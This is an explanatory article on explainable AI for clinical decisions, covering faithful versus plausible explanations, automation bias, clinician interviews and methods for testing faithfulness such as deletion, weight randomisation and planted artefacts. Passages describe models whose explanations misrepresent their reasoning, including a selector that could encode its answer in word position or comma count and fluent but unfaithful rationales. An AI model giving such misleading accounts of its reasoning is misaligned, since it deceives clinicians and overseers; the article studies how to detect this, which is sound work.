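# Reconciling AI explanations with what users expect in healthcare and other high-stakes decisions

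## What an AI explanation is, and what makes it faithful or plausible

AI systems advise people who make consequential decisions in medicine, law, lending and hiring. In a hospital, such a system might estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate overnight, and a clinician then decides what to do. Many of these systems also give an explanation, meaning whatever the system presents to the user as the reason for its output. Researchers in explainable AI produce and test these explanations, and they hope clinicians will use them to catch the system's errors and act on its good advice. This is harder when an explanation describes the system correctly but seems wrong to the clinician, or when it sounds right but describes the system incorrectly.

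In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) presented a case of this kind to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians looked at a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will set off the hospital's early-warning score. For one patient, it displayed two lists of three factors, each from a different explanation method. The warning was correct both times, but the first list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm and the second left it out. A clinician who had only the second list would have received a correct warning with reasons that seemed irrelevant. A senior nurse also saw little value in length of stay as a reason, since staff already know that long stays bring complications.

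Most of the group did not mind the mismatch, provided that the warning was right, because they would examine the patient anyway. But the researchers had chosen cases in which it was right, so the interviews tell us little about what a clinician does with odd reasons and a false alarm. What each of the fourteen brought to the screen was a user expectation: a belief, formed before seeing the explanation, about what the model should answer and on what grounds. (A model is the trained program that turns the patient's data into a prediction.)

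### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input, such as a lab value or a region of an image, a share of the responsibility for the output. A heatmap displays these shares as colours over an image, marking the regions that influenced the output most. Two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, appear often in the medical literature. SHAP, which is based on game theory, averages what each input adds to the output across all possible combinations of the other inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour for inputs close to a single patient's, then uses the simple model to identify which inputs were important. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, found that most methods for explaining an existing model are attributions. They describe a study of early puberty in which LIME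 showed that the model used the hormone levels on which specialists base the diagnosis.

An example-based explanation shows earlier cases that the model treats as similar to the current one. A dermatologist might see a new photograph of a mole beside five old ones, each with its biopsy result. Markus and colleagues also classify counterfactuals as example-based explanations. A counterfactual describes a changed version of the patient that would produce a different output, for instance one with the insulin level at which a diabetes model would give a risk of 51%.

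Some models are simple enough to read directly and serve as their own explanation. These are usually short lists of rules, small decision trees or scores that add up points. Size matters as much as type, and Markus and colleagues point out that a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers have caught at least one dangerous error by reading a model directly. Their additive model of pneumonia risk assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma, and they corrected it.

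A written rationale is an explanation in sentences that a language model produces for its own answer or for another model's. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue for such rationales using the example of a recommended change of dose. A typical attribution for that recommendation would read age +0.12, blood pressure -0.08, kidney function +0.15. They see these numbers as a response to "How did the algorithm decide?", whereas a practitioner wants to know "Why does this make sense?" A rationale can draw on treatment guidelines and the patient's history, but it may not show how the algorithm decided.

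### An invented deterioration score

The score in this example is invented. It is a readable additive model that works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient will deteriorate. Log-odds are convenient because the contributions of separate factors add up.

| Term | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline, before any facts about this patient | -2.0 |
| Breathing rate | +0.9 |
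| Lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) | +0.7 |
| Blood test ordered at 3 a.m. | +0.8 |
| Age | -0.1 |
| Total | 0.3 |

The total of 0.3 converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^-0.3), or about 57%. The baseline alone would give about 12%. Without the 3 a.m. term, the total would be -0.5 and the probability about 38%, so if the ward's threshold for an alert were 50%, there would be an alert only with the hour of the blood test included.

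A doctor who reads this list will accept the breathing rate and the lactate but may well object to the third factor, because the time on a laboratory order is not a symptom. The list is still correct about the score, which does add 0.8 for that order.

Hospital records support such a factor more than one might expect. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and asked how well 272 laboratory tests predicted survival three years later. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night, so the order itself carries information about how worried somebody was. For 118 of the 174 tests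 that improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

If a model links blood tests at night to worse outcomes, that does not mean the tests harm patients. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how many hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A 3 a.m. order might therefore reflect concern about the patient on one ward and be routine on another. In some models, a factor of this sort is an artefact, which is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A hospital's marker on an X-ray is one example.

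Real models do rely on the process of care. *Conformance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring for Early Detection of Sepsis Deterioration* uses SHAP to rank the features of a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The rate at which a patient's treatment departs from the standard pathway ranks first. The pace of clinical activity also ranks high, above several laboratory values.

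The doctor's objection also depends on how the doctor reads the number. In *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues split an explanation into the evidence that comes out of the model and the meaning that a person attaches to it. The evidence in the invented score is "+0.8". One reader may take it to mean that the late test is dangerous, another that a colleague was worried at 3 a.m., and the second reading is much better.

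### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms come from research on language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. People tend to be convinced by reasons that agree with what they already know. One doctor whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed, a senior neonatal specialist, preferred one method's list because it fitted what the doctor already believed. The doctor was judging the list's plausibility and had no way to judge its faithfulness from the screen.

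An explanation can have either property without the other. The clinical examples in this table are invented, and three use the score above.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The list shows breathing rate at +0.9, and the score does add 0.9 for it. | The list shows the 3 a.m. blood test at +0.8, and the score does add 0.8 for it. |
| Unfaithful | A written rationale attributes the alert to falling blood pressure, which is not among the score's inputs. | A heatmap marks an empty corner of a chest X-ray, although blanking out that corner leaves the output unchanged. |

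The lower-left cell, where an explanation is plausible but unfaithful, is the dangerous one. An implausible explanation gives the reader a reason to check it, but nothing about the blood-pressure rationale would make a busy doctor suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, they argue, because the judge believes it to be the model's reasoning. They add that a text generator trained on human explanations learns to produce plausible text, which isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

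Asking clinicians whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should also verify the claim when a model's makers call it inherently interpretable. The invented score passes this check easily because the list and the calculation are the same thing. An attribution for a large neural network only approximates the calculation, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and kinds of input, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. The tests for this are mostly experiments on the model, such as deleting an input and recording whether the output changes.

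Even a faithful explanation can mislead a reader who expects it to work differently. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg, examines systems with two parts. The first part selects words from a text, and the second classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words count as faithful by the usual standard because the second part receives nothing else. But the first part can encode the answer in its selection, for example through the position of the words or the number of commas. To test whether this was possible, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the pattern of selection without the words. On one set of film reviews, it reached 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that the usual standard does not rule out such a code, but it does not prove that the systems used one.

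Jacovi and Goldberg regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because the user wants to understand the decision and has not asked to be persuaded of it, least of all when the model is wrong. Meske and colleagues would put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm where that suits the user, but they also list faithfulness among the things a designer must secure. The two positions are closer than they look. A rationale based on treatment guidelines gives the doctor a medical argument to check against the patient, and it can be useful however the model reached its output. It does harm when the doctor mistakes it for an account of how the model works, and a fluent paragraph under an alert encourages that mistake.

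### Trust, reliance and automation bias

A clinician's trust in a system is different from their reliance on its advice. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, namely how far a person's decision moves towards the system's advice. An operator may trust an aid but leave it off because they have no time to engage it. Someone with little trust in an aid may still follow it to save time or reduce their workload, two of the influences that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists.

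Over-reliance means following advice that is worse than one's own judgement, and under-reliance means ignoring advice that is better. Lee and See give examples of both from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Appropriate reliance means following advice only when it is better than one's own judgement. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a system and how reliable it is, either case by case or overall.

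Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use slightly different definitions: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The two sets of definitions nearly always agree for a yes-or-no diagnosis but can differ for numerical estimates. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 10%, the system puts it at 40%, and the true figure is 30%. The system's advice is incorrect, but moving towards it would still improve the doctor's estimate. Raees and Papangelis also warn against reading too much into users' agreement with a system. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well but will also accept all its mistakes.

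Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mosier and colleagues' definition, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers two kinds of error: missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and following the machine when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on the second kind. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers set the error rate,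 these figures show how far a wrong suggestion can sway a reader, not how often this happens in a clinic. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of it.

### Two separate questions

Anyone who builds or judges an explanation therefore needs to check both whether it is true to the model and whether it helps people make better decisions. Passing one check does not guarantee passing the other. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as its reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached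 its output.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, like the 3 a.m. entry in the invented score. A doctor who finds that entry absurd may dismiss a correct alert because of it. This risk matters most when the patient looks well, and *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* notes that deterioration alerts sometimes go off for patients who appear normal.

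Medical research has so far put more effort into producing explanations than into studying how they affect decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for sepsis in intensive care, counted 64 studies that reported explanations, mostly attributions. The leading factors were often clinically plausible, such as age, lactate and organ function. Few of the studies showed how an explanation would change what a clinician does.

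## Finding out what users expect and how they read an explanation

Whether an explanation contradicts a user depends on what the user expected of the model, which people seldom say unless asked. Designers can ask before they build anything. They can use a prototype to interview users, have experts mark the evidence they would rely on, or have users predict the model's answers.

### Asking before building

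Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) used a set of cards as their prototype in *EUCA*. They interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area, none with technical knowledge of AI, about AI tools that would estimate the price of a house, predict the participant's risk of diabetes, drive a car or identify birds for a biology exam. In the first round, they asked participants what they would want explained, without showing them examples. In the second, they showed them cards, each with one form of explanation, such as a bar chart of factors or a similar earlier case. Participants chose, ranked and combined the cards, and could sketch their own.

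The order matters because a card suggests an answer. Cards are also easy to change, and after five interviews the team dropped some versions that people could not interpret, including a table of rules. The cards contained placeholder content instead of a real model's output, so the interviews show which forms of explanation people wanted, but not whether they would notice a wrong reason.

An interviewer can record what a clinician expects in each case. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) did this with five psychologists at a Danish online clinic in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. Each psychologist read an invented patient's record and was asked to name a suitable treatment before running the model. Both the psychologist and the interviewer could then see any conflict between the psychologist's answer and the model's.

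Designers can ask people to outline the part of an image that would justify a particular answer, then compare the outline with the model's heatmap. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, collected such outlines from lay people for 89 everyday photographs. One group outlined the evidence for the correct label and another the evidence for a wrong one. A hospital could usefully ask clinicians to outline the evidence for a wrong answer, because this shows what they think a mistaken model would have looked at. Copying the study's exclusion rule would be riskier. The researchers excluded 95 of the 160 people in the first group because their outlines strayed too far from the average, which suggests inattention in a simple task but might reflect a real difference of opinion among radiologists.

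Asking users to predict the model's answer measures what they believe about the model, which can differ from their own judgment of the case. A doctor may be sure that a patient has pneumonia and equally sure that the model will miss it. Yang and his co-authors also used this method and built a theory on the results.

### Surprise and the wish for an explanation

People want an explanation most when the output surprises them. Most of the participants Jin and colleagues interviewed would question a prediction that clashed with their own, and the majority wanted to know the reasons for it. Some who felt sure of their own judgement would lose trust and not look into it further, and others would turn to a human expert. Participants were less interested in the reasons when the prediction matched their own, and some would not look at an explanation at all. The few who still wanted one had a use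 for it, such as defending the price of their house to a buyer or finding out how to lower their risk of diabetes.

When the AI's answer surprised them, many participants asked for a list of the key factors so that they could compare the AI's criteria with their own. One thought the AI might be "checking things that I've never thought about". Others wanted to see the input, in case the AI lacked a fact they knew, and wanted a way to add it. One participant used similar cases to judge the size of the disagreement, reasoning that the AI might need only some improvement if the participant's own answer appeared among those cases, but might be completely unreliable if it didn't. Jin and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual explanation should contrast the AI's answer with the one the user expected.

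Clinicians seem to behave similarly. In the intensive-care interviews described earlier, the doctors and nurses especially valued explanations in unfamiliar situations and complex decisions (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2025, *When Explanations Differ*, preprint).

This habit saves time, but a model can reach the expected answer by relying on an artefact, and a user who agrees with the answer has little reason to open the explanation that would reveal it. A designer who wants users to catch such errors cannot leave them to decide when to read the explanation.

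### What clinicians and patients ask for

Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, used a Delphi survey to ask experts what makes a good explanation in medical AI. In this kind of survey, experts rate a list of items and then rate a revised list in a second round. The 39 participants were clinicians, AI developers and scholars of explanation from fields such as psychology and law, and 32 answered the second round. The table shows the share who rated each attribute 5 or higher on a seven-point scale of importance.

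| Attribute | What the explanation should do | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-aware | Suit the purpose for which someone needs it | 97% |
| Comprehensible | Be clear to its users | 94% |
| Informative | Close the gap in the user's knowledge | 94% |
| User-aware | Suit the user's needs and abilities | 91% |
| Domain-aware | Use the terms of the field | 91% |
| Communicates uncertainty | Show how certain the prediction is | 91% |
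| Context-aware | Bear on the decision at hand | 88% |
| Faithful | Match how the system turns inputs into outputs | 84% |
| Objective | Leave little room for subjective interpretation | 81% |

The researchers classed these nine as "important and critical" because at least 80% of the experts supported them. They classed several others as desirable. Interactivity and robustness to small changes in the input each had 75% support. Causal information, insight into the system's logic and answers to "why this and not that?" each had 72%, and answers to "what would happen if?" had 66%.

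Faithfulness ranks eighth in this list, but the difference between it and comprehensibility is only three of the 32 respondents, so the ranking means little. The figure for causal information is also hard to interpret. Many developers commented that models which learn correlations cannot supply it, so some low ratings may reflect what is feasible rather than what people want.

Clinicians make more specific requests when they are looking at a specific explanation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All fifteen looked at the same patient, for whom a prototype used seven laboratory values to predict a high risk of acute worsening of heart failure. They saw a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule from a method called Anchors that states conditions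 sufficient to determine the model's prediction.

Twelve of the fifteen ranked the SHAP chart first, mostly because they could take it in quickly. Many dismissed the rule, which named only two laboratory values, as something they already knew. Even the chart lacked information they wanted, such as normal ranges and the trend in each value. One cardiologist said a risk of 83% means little on its own, but a tenfold rise would be a reason to phone the patient at once. Eight participants wanted to combine explanations, and one proposed showing the chart by default and the counterfactuals after a click.

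Participants liked the chart partly because it matched what they expected. Ten said it agreed with their own clinical view that NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, matters most. Two senior cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility beforehand. The ranking therefore shows which formats clinicians prefer when the reasons are ones they expect, and they might rank the formats differently if the reasons seemed odd.

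The Danish psychologists had more surprises. Their model recommended one of four treatments based on questionnaires and background facts about the patient. It showed a range of probabilities for each treatment, with the factors for and against it. One invented patient had low total scores on every questionnaire, which left the psychologists unsure. The explanation pointed to a single answer, overlooked by several of the psychologists, in which the patient reported a phobia. They could check that answer in the record within seconds, and it changed how they saw the case.

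All five psychologists objected that the model did not use what patients wrote in their own words. They relied on those passages to spot suicide risk or a problem that the clinic does not treat. The psychologists read the displayed uncertainty correctly, although they mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" that the researchers had defined for them. When the explanation listed background facts about the patient, such as demographics, some wanted to know why these should matter. One complained that "it doesn't tell the story why the item is important".

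Clinicians want other information about a model besides an explanation of its predictions. Those interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) stressed that they need to know about the model's background as well as its predictions. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Respondents consistently asked for explanations, but they ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias as more important than explainability in deciding whether to trust a model. A good explanation therefore probably won't persuade clinicians to trust a model if they doubt that anyone has validated it.

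There is less evidence from patients, whom Kyrimi and colleagues did not include in their survey. The closest evidence comes from the diabetes task in *EUCA*, in which members of the public imagined receiving a prediction. They asked how accurate the tool was, which factors it used and which of those they could change. Several wanted to know whether the training data included people of their own sex or ethnic group. One participant wanted to know only the accuracy, because judging how the AI reached its decision would take medical knowledge. Another would study the explanation to discredit the prediction if an insurer used it to raise premiums.

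### How people revise their guess about the model

Interviews record what people say they want. Yang and colleagues tried to predict what people will conclude from a given heatmap, using a three-step theory.

The theory's first step is that, without other information, people assume the AI decides as they would. This starting belief is P(c | x), the probability that a person expects the AI to give image x the label c.

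Next comes a comparison. The person looks at the heatmap, e, and compares it with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The theory measures the similarity, s, pixel by pixel:

s = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the AI's heatmap, and dᵢ is its brightness in the average heatmap that people drew for that label. The result is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. The theory then converts similarity into a measure of fit:

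p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − s))

The number λ sets how steeply the fit falls as the heatmaps diverge. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the less alike two things look, the less people apply what they know about one to the other.

In the last step, the person updates the starting belief by Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

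The new belief in a label is the old belief multiplied by how well the heatmap fits that label, divided by the sum of the same product over all the labels being considered.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and thinks there is an 80% chance the model will answer "pneumonia" and a 20% chance it will answer "heart failure". The model's heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the region the doctor would mark for pneumonia and 0.8 to the region for heart failure. With λ at 4, the heatmap fits pneumonia e^-2, or about 0.14, times as well as it fits heart failure. After seeing the heatmap, the doctor's belief that the model answered "pneumonia" falls from 80% to about 35%.

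Now suppose the heatmap marks the hospital's label in the corner of the film, which is equally unlike both regions. The two fits are then equal and cancel out, so the belief stays at 80%. The formula covers only which answer the person thinks the AI gave, and has no term for the thought that the AI relied on something no doctor would use.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people the 89 photographs and asked which of two labels an image-recognition network had chosen. The network had been right on 30 photographs and wrong on 59. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw heatmaps.

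Without heatmaps, people guessed that the network had chosen the correct label in 73% of trials, more than twice as often as it actually had. The researchers take this as evidence that people project their own judgement onto the AI. The result fits equally well with a general belief that such systems are accurate, because both would lead to the same guess on easy photographs.

Heatmaps helped people recognise the network's mistakes. They raised people's chance of predicting its answer by about 14 percentage points on photographs it got wrong, but lowered that chance by about 3 points on those it got right, since a network can rely on strange regions and still be correct. The average gain over all 89 photographs was 8 points, but the heatmap made predictions worse on 33 of them.

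The theory's predictions closely matched people's answers across photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Some of that agreement comes from the starting belief alone. In a stricter test, the researchers left out one photograph at a time when setting λ, then predicted people's answers for it. The full theory had a smaller error than a version that ignored the heatmap. It also did better than versions with a different measure of similarity or a different curve.

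Designers can use outlines collected in advance to flag cases in which a heatmap is likely to mislead. The evidence so far covers lay people, everyday photographs and heatmaps, and Yang and colleagues say that explanations given as lists of factors or as text need their own tests. Clinicians also usually see the model's answer and have to judge whether it is right, which is a different task from guessing it.

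### Taking an attribution for a cause

Readers often mistake an attribution, which describes the model, for a description of the disease. Jin and colleagues usually saw this when participants were looking for ways to improve their result. One noticed that body weight had a longer bar than exercise in the diabetes chart and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. Another would have focused on blood sugar and ignored calorie intake, although the two interact. Only a few asked for firmer evidence before acting.

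The bar for exercise could be short for reasons unrelated to its effect on the body. The patients in the training data may all have exercised about equally, or their weight may already have given the model the same information. In the invented deterioration score, cancelling the 3 a.m. blood test would lower the score without helping the patient.

Readers can make the same mistake with counterfactuals, because they are phrased as changes that somebody could make. A cardiologist whom Haas and colleagues interviewed worried that the table might prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise the patient's haemoglobin. The internist pointed out that doctors cannot influence NT-proBNP directly. Jin and colleagues recommend that the interface warn users that changing an important factor may not change the outcome.

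### Reading intention into highlighted words

Readers also attribute motives to the system. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel found that people attributed emotions and intentions to simple animated shapes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people do the same with models, and call this social attribution. Someone who sees highlighted words in a text forms an idea of why the system picked them. One reader may assume that the system summarised the text and then decided from the summary, while another may assume that it decided first and then picked out supporting evidence.

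Both readers can be wrong even if the highlights are faithful in the usual sense. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review whose writer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. A two-part system wrongly classes the review as negative. The first part responds to the word "Iran", which went with negative reviews in the training data, but passes only the word "disappointed" to the second part, which makes the official decision. A reader sees "disappointed" and concludes that the system made an understandable mistake. In a hospital, a system might likewise respond to the name of a referring clinic but highlight "breathless".

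They propose building the system so that one of these readings is true. The model first decides from the whole text. A second component then selects words to highlight, and the system checks that the model would reach the same decision from those words alone. A reader who takes the highlighted words as supporting evidence will then be right, although other words may also have influenced the decision.

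Text explanations have also misled people about who did the reasoning. Some participants in *EUCA* saw a list of if-then rules meant to describe what the AI had learned, and mistook them for instructions that people had given it.

### Confident misreading

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, an online study with 200 people, Xuan, Small and colleagues found that clearer explanations do not necessarily prevent these errors. The researchers used two kinds of model simple enough to read directly, so every explanation was faithful. Participants saw four types of explanation: the structure of the model, a plot of its decision boundaries, a counterfactual and a ranking of factors by importance. For each explanation, they judged one statement about something it contained and one about something it left out. A counterfactual, for example, leaves out the importance of each factor.

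People understood the ranking of factors and the plot best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions most readily from these two explanations. The counterfactual and the model's structure were harder to understand but misled fewer people. Confidence was a good guide to whether someone had grasped what an explanation contained, but people who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

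This is relevant to the cardiologists' preference for the SHAP chart, which also displays factors by importance. They liked it because it was quick to read, but ease of reading did not prevent misunderstandings among the participants in this study. The counterfactual table, which was harder to read, caused a different problem in the German interviews. Six of the fifteen clinicians at first thought its three rows were successive measurements of one patient, even though the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. The interviewers discovered the mistake because they were present to hear the clinicians describe what they saw.

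A designer can use Xuan and colleagues' method to test an explanation with paired statements. For the deterioration score, the first statement might be "The 3 a.m. blood test raised this patient's score," and the second "Moving the test to the daytime would make this patient safer." The list of factors supports the first statement but gives no information about the second. A clinician who confidently accepts both has misread the list, and asking whether the list was clear would not have revealed the mistake.

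## Checking that an explanation is faithful to the model

A clinician who reads an explanation correctly can still misunderstand the model if the explanation is unfaithful, and medical expertise gives little protection against this. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend a series of image models. Each model came with a heatmap and a score from 0 to 1 for how faithful the heatmap was to the model. On chest X-rays, the doctors' recommendations tended to depend on whether the heatmap marked the diseased part of the lung, although some heatmaps that marked it had scores close to zero. The students, who could not read the X-rays, relied more on the score.

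To check that an explanation is faithful, a tester has to experiment on the model. Deleting features is the easiest experiment because it only requires running the model on altered inputs. Randomising the weights requires a copy of the model, and planting an artefact requires training a new model.

### Deleting what the explanation names

The tester removes a feature listed as important in the explanation and runs the model again. In the invented deterioration score, removing the night-time blood test lowers the probability from about 57% to about 38%, which matches its contribution of +0.8. The tester should also remove a feature listed as minor. Removing the age term only raises the probability from about 57% to about 60%.

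To check whether a heatmap is faithful to an image model, testers blank out the regions it ranks highest, a few at a time, and plot the model's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence drops early, so the area under this deletion curve is small. For an insertion curve, testers start with a blank image and restore the highest-ranked regions first, so a faithful heatmap gives a large area. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 studies of medical imaging, recommends deletion curves with five to ten steps for X-rays and CT scans. Testers can also use deletion to compare attribution methods. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, researchers set the highest-ranked values in brain scans to zero and recorded how much they had to delete before the model did no better than chance.

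*A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* reports deletion and insertion curves for a model for retinal photographs. For glaucoma, the area under the curve was 0.33 for deletion and 0.45 for insertion, which suggests that the heatmaps marked a region the model needed. For cataract, the areas were 0.64 and 0.62. A random ranking of regions would also give two nearly equal areas, so the cataract heatmaps did no better than chance. However, the test used only five photographs per disease.

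Deletion can also make an input unrealistic. A chest X-ray with a black square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change only because the model handles unfamiliar images badly. Similarly, a breathing rate of zero in a patient record would mean the patient is dead, so a tester would do better to substitute a normal value. Han and colleagues mention the remedy of deleting the same features from the training data and retraining the model. This makes the altered inputs familiar, but the tester is then studying a different model from the one the hospital uses.

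Researchers can also check what a model relies on by making realistic changes to its input. *RoentMod* edits normal chest X-rays to add signs of disease. Its developers discarded the edited images that readers judged unrealistic, then measured how other models' predictions for each condition changed. If adding one disease also raises the prediction for an unrelated one, the model may be using a shortcut.

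Testers who delete features one at a time can miss those that can substitute for each other. Suppose a model raises an alert if either lactate or breathing rate is high, and a patient has both. Removing either one alone does not change the alert, even though it depends entirely on these two features. Testers should therefore delete related features together as well as one at a time.

For explanations that include a simple model, as LIME's do, Han and colleagues propose a direct score. The tester makes many slightly altered versions of the patient's data and measures how often the simple model gives the same or nearly the same output as the full one. A score of 0.95 means that the models agree on 95% of these nearby cases. The score doesn't show whether they agree on patients who differ more, a limit that *Evaluating Explainability* describes as local fidelity.

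### Randomising the weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Replacing them with random numbers erases everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that describes the network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised image-recognition networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also trained networks to memorise shuffled image labels and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

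Heatmaps from plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which applies a similar idea to larger regions, also passed. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any model. A guided backpropagation heatmap that outlines a tumour might well convince a radiologist, even though the method would produce nearly the same heatmap from an untrained network.

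Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap after several of the model's layers were randomized. Someone looking at the heatmaps would not have noticed that the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer was gone.

Researchers have used the test to rule out heatmap methods for medical images. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared heatmaps from glaucoma models trained on correct labels with those from models trained on shuffled labels. For guided backpropagation, the median correlation between the two sets reached 0.75, and the researchers dropped that method and one other.

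Failing a randomization-based sanity check is weaker evidence that an explanation method ignores the model than it first seemed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for other reasons. For example, some comparisons discard the signs of the attributions, even though those signs carry meaning in certain methods.

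A tester also needs to know how much a heatmap should change after randomisation. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* uses two reference points. The upper one is the agreement between heatmaps from two halves of a set of 25 trained output layers, and the lower one is the agreement between heatmaps for two different images of the same disease. If a heatmap's agreement with the original stays near the upper point after randomisation, the heatmap is not responding to the model.

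Passing a weight-randomization test shows only that a heatmap depends on the model's weights. A program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and drew a heatmap from the output would also pass, even though its heatmap wouldn't explain the model's predictions.

### Planting an artefact

Nobody knows what a perfectly faithful heatmap of a real hospital model would look like. A tester can get around this by training a model to rely on a feature the tester has chosen. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one version, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort the X-rays by bone age. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

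They first confirmed that the network relied on the artefact by adding it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counting how many switched to the class that went with the artefact. The network qualified if more than 85% switched. For comparison, they used normal networks in which fewer than 10% switched.

When an image contained the tag or the stripes, attributions from a network that relied on them generally highlighted them. Attributions worked less well for the blur. On images without the artefact, explanations of networks with and without the fault were too similar to tell them apart reliably. People who don't suspect an artefact are usually in this situation, because they have no reason to pick out images that contain it. Attributions also sometimes highlighted the artefact for a network that ignored it. People who used the explanations without being warned about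 the artefact did not detect the faulty models either.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), found that the heatmaps may hold more information than people can see. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model relied on an artefact. It succeeded even on images without the artefact, where a person could see no difference. This could help a developer who can train such a classifier, but not a clinician looking at a heatmap.

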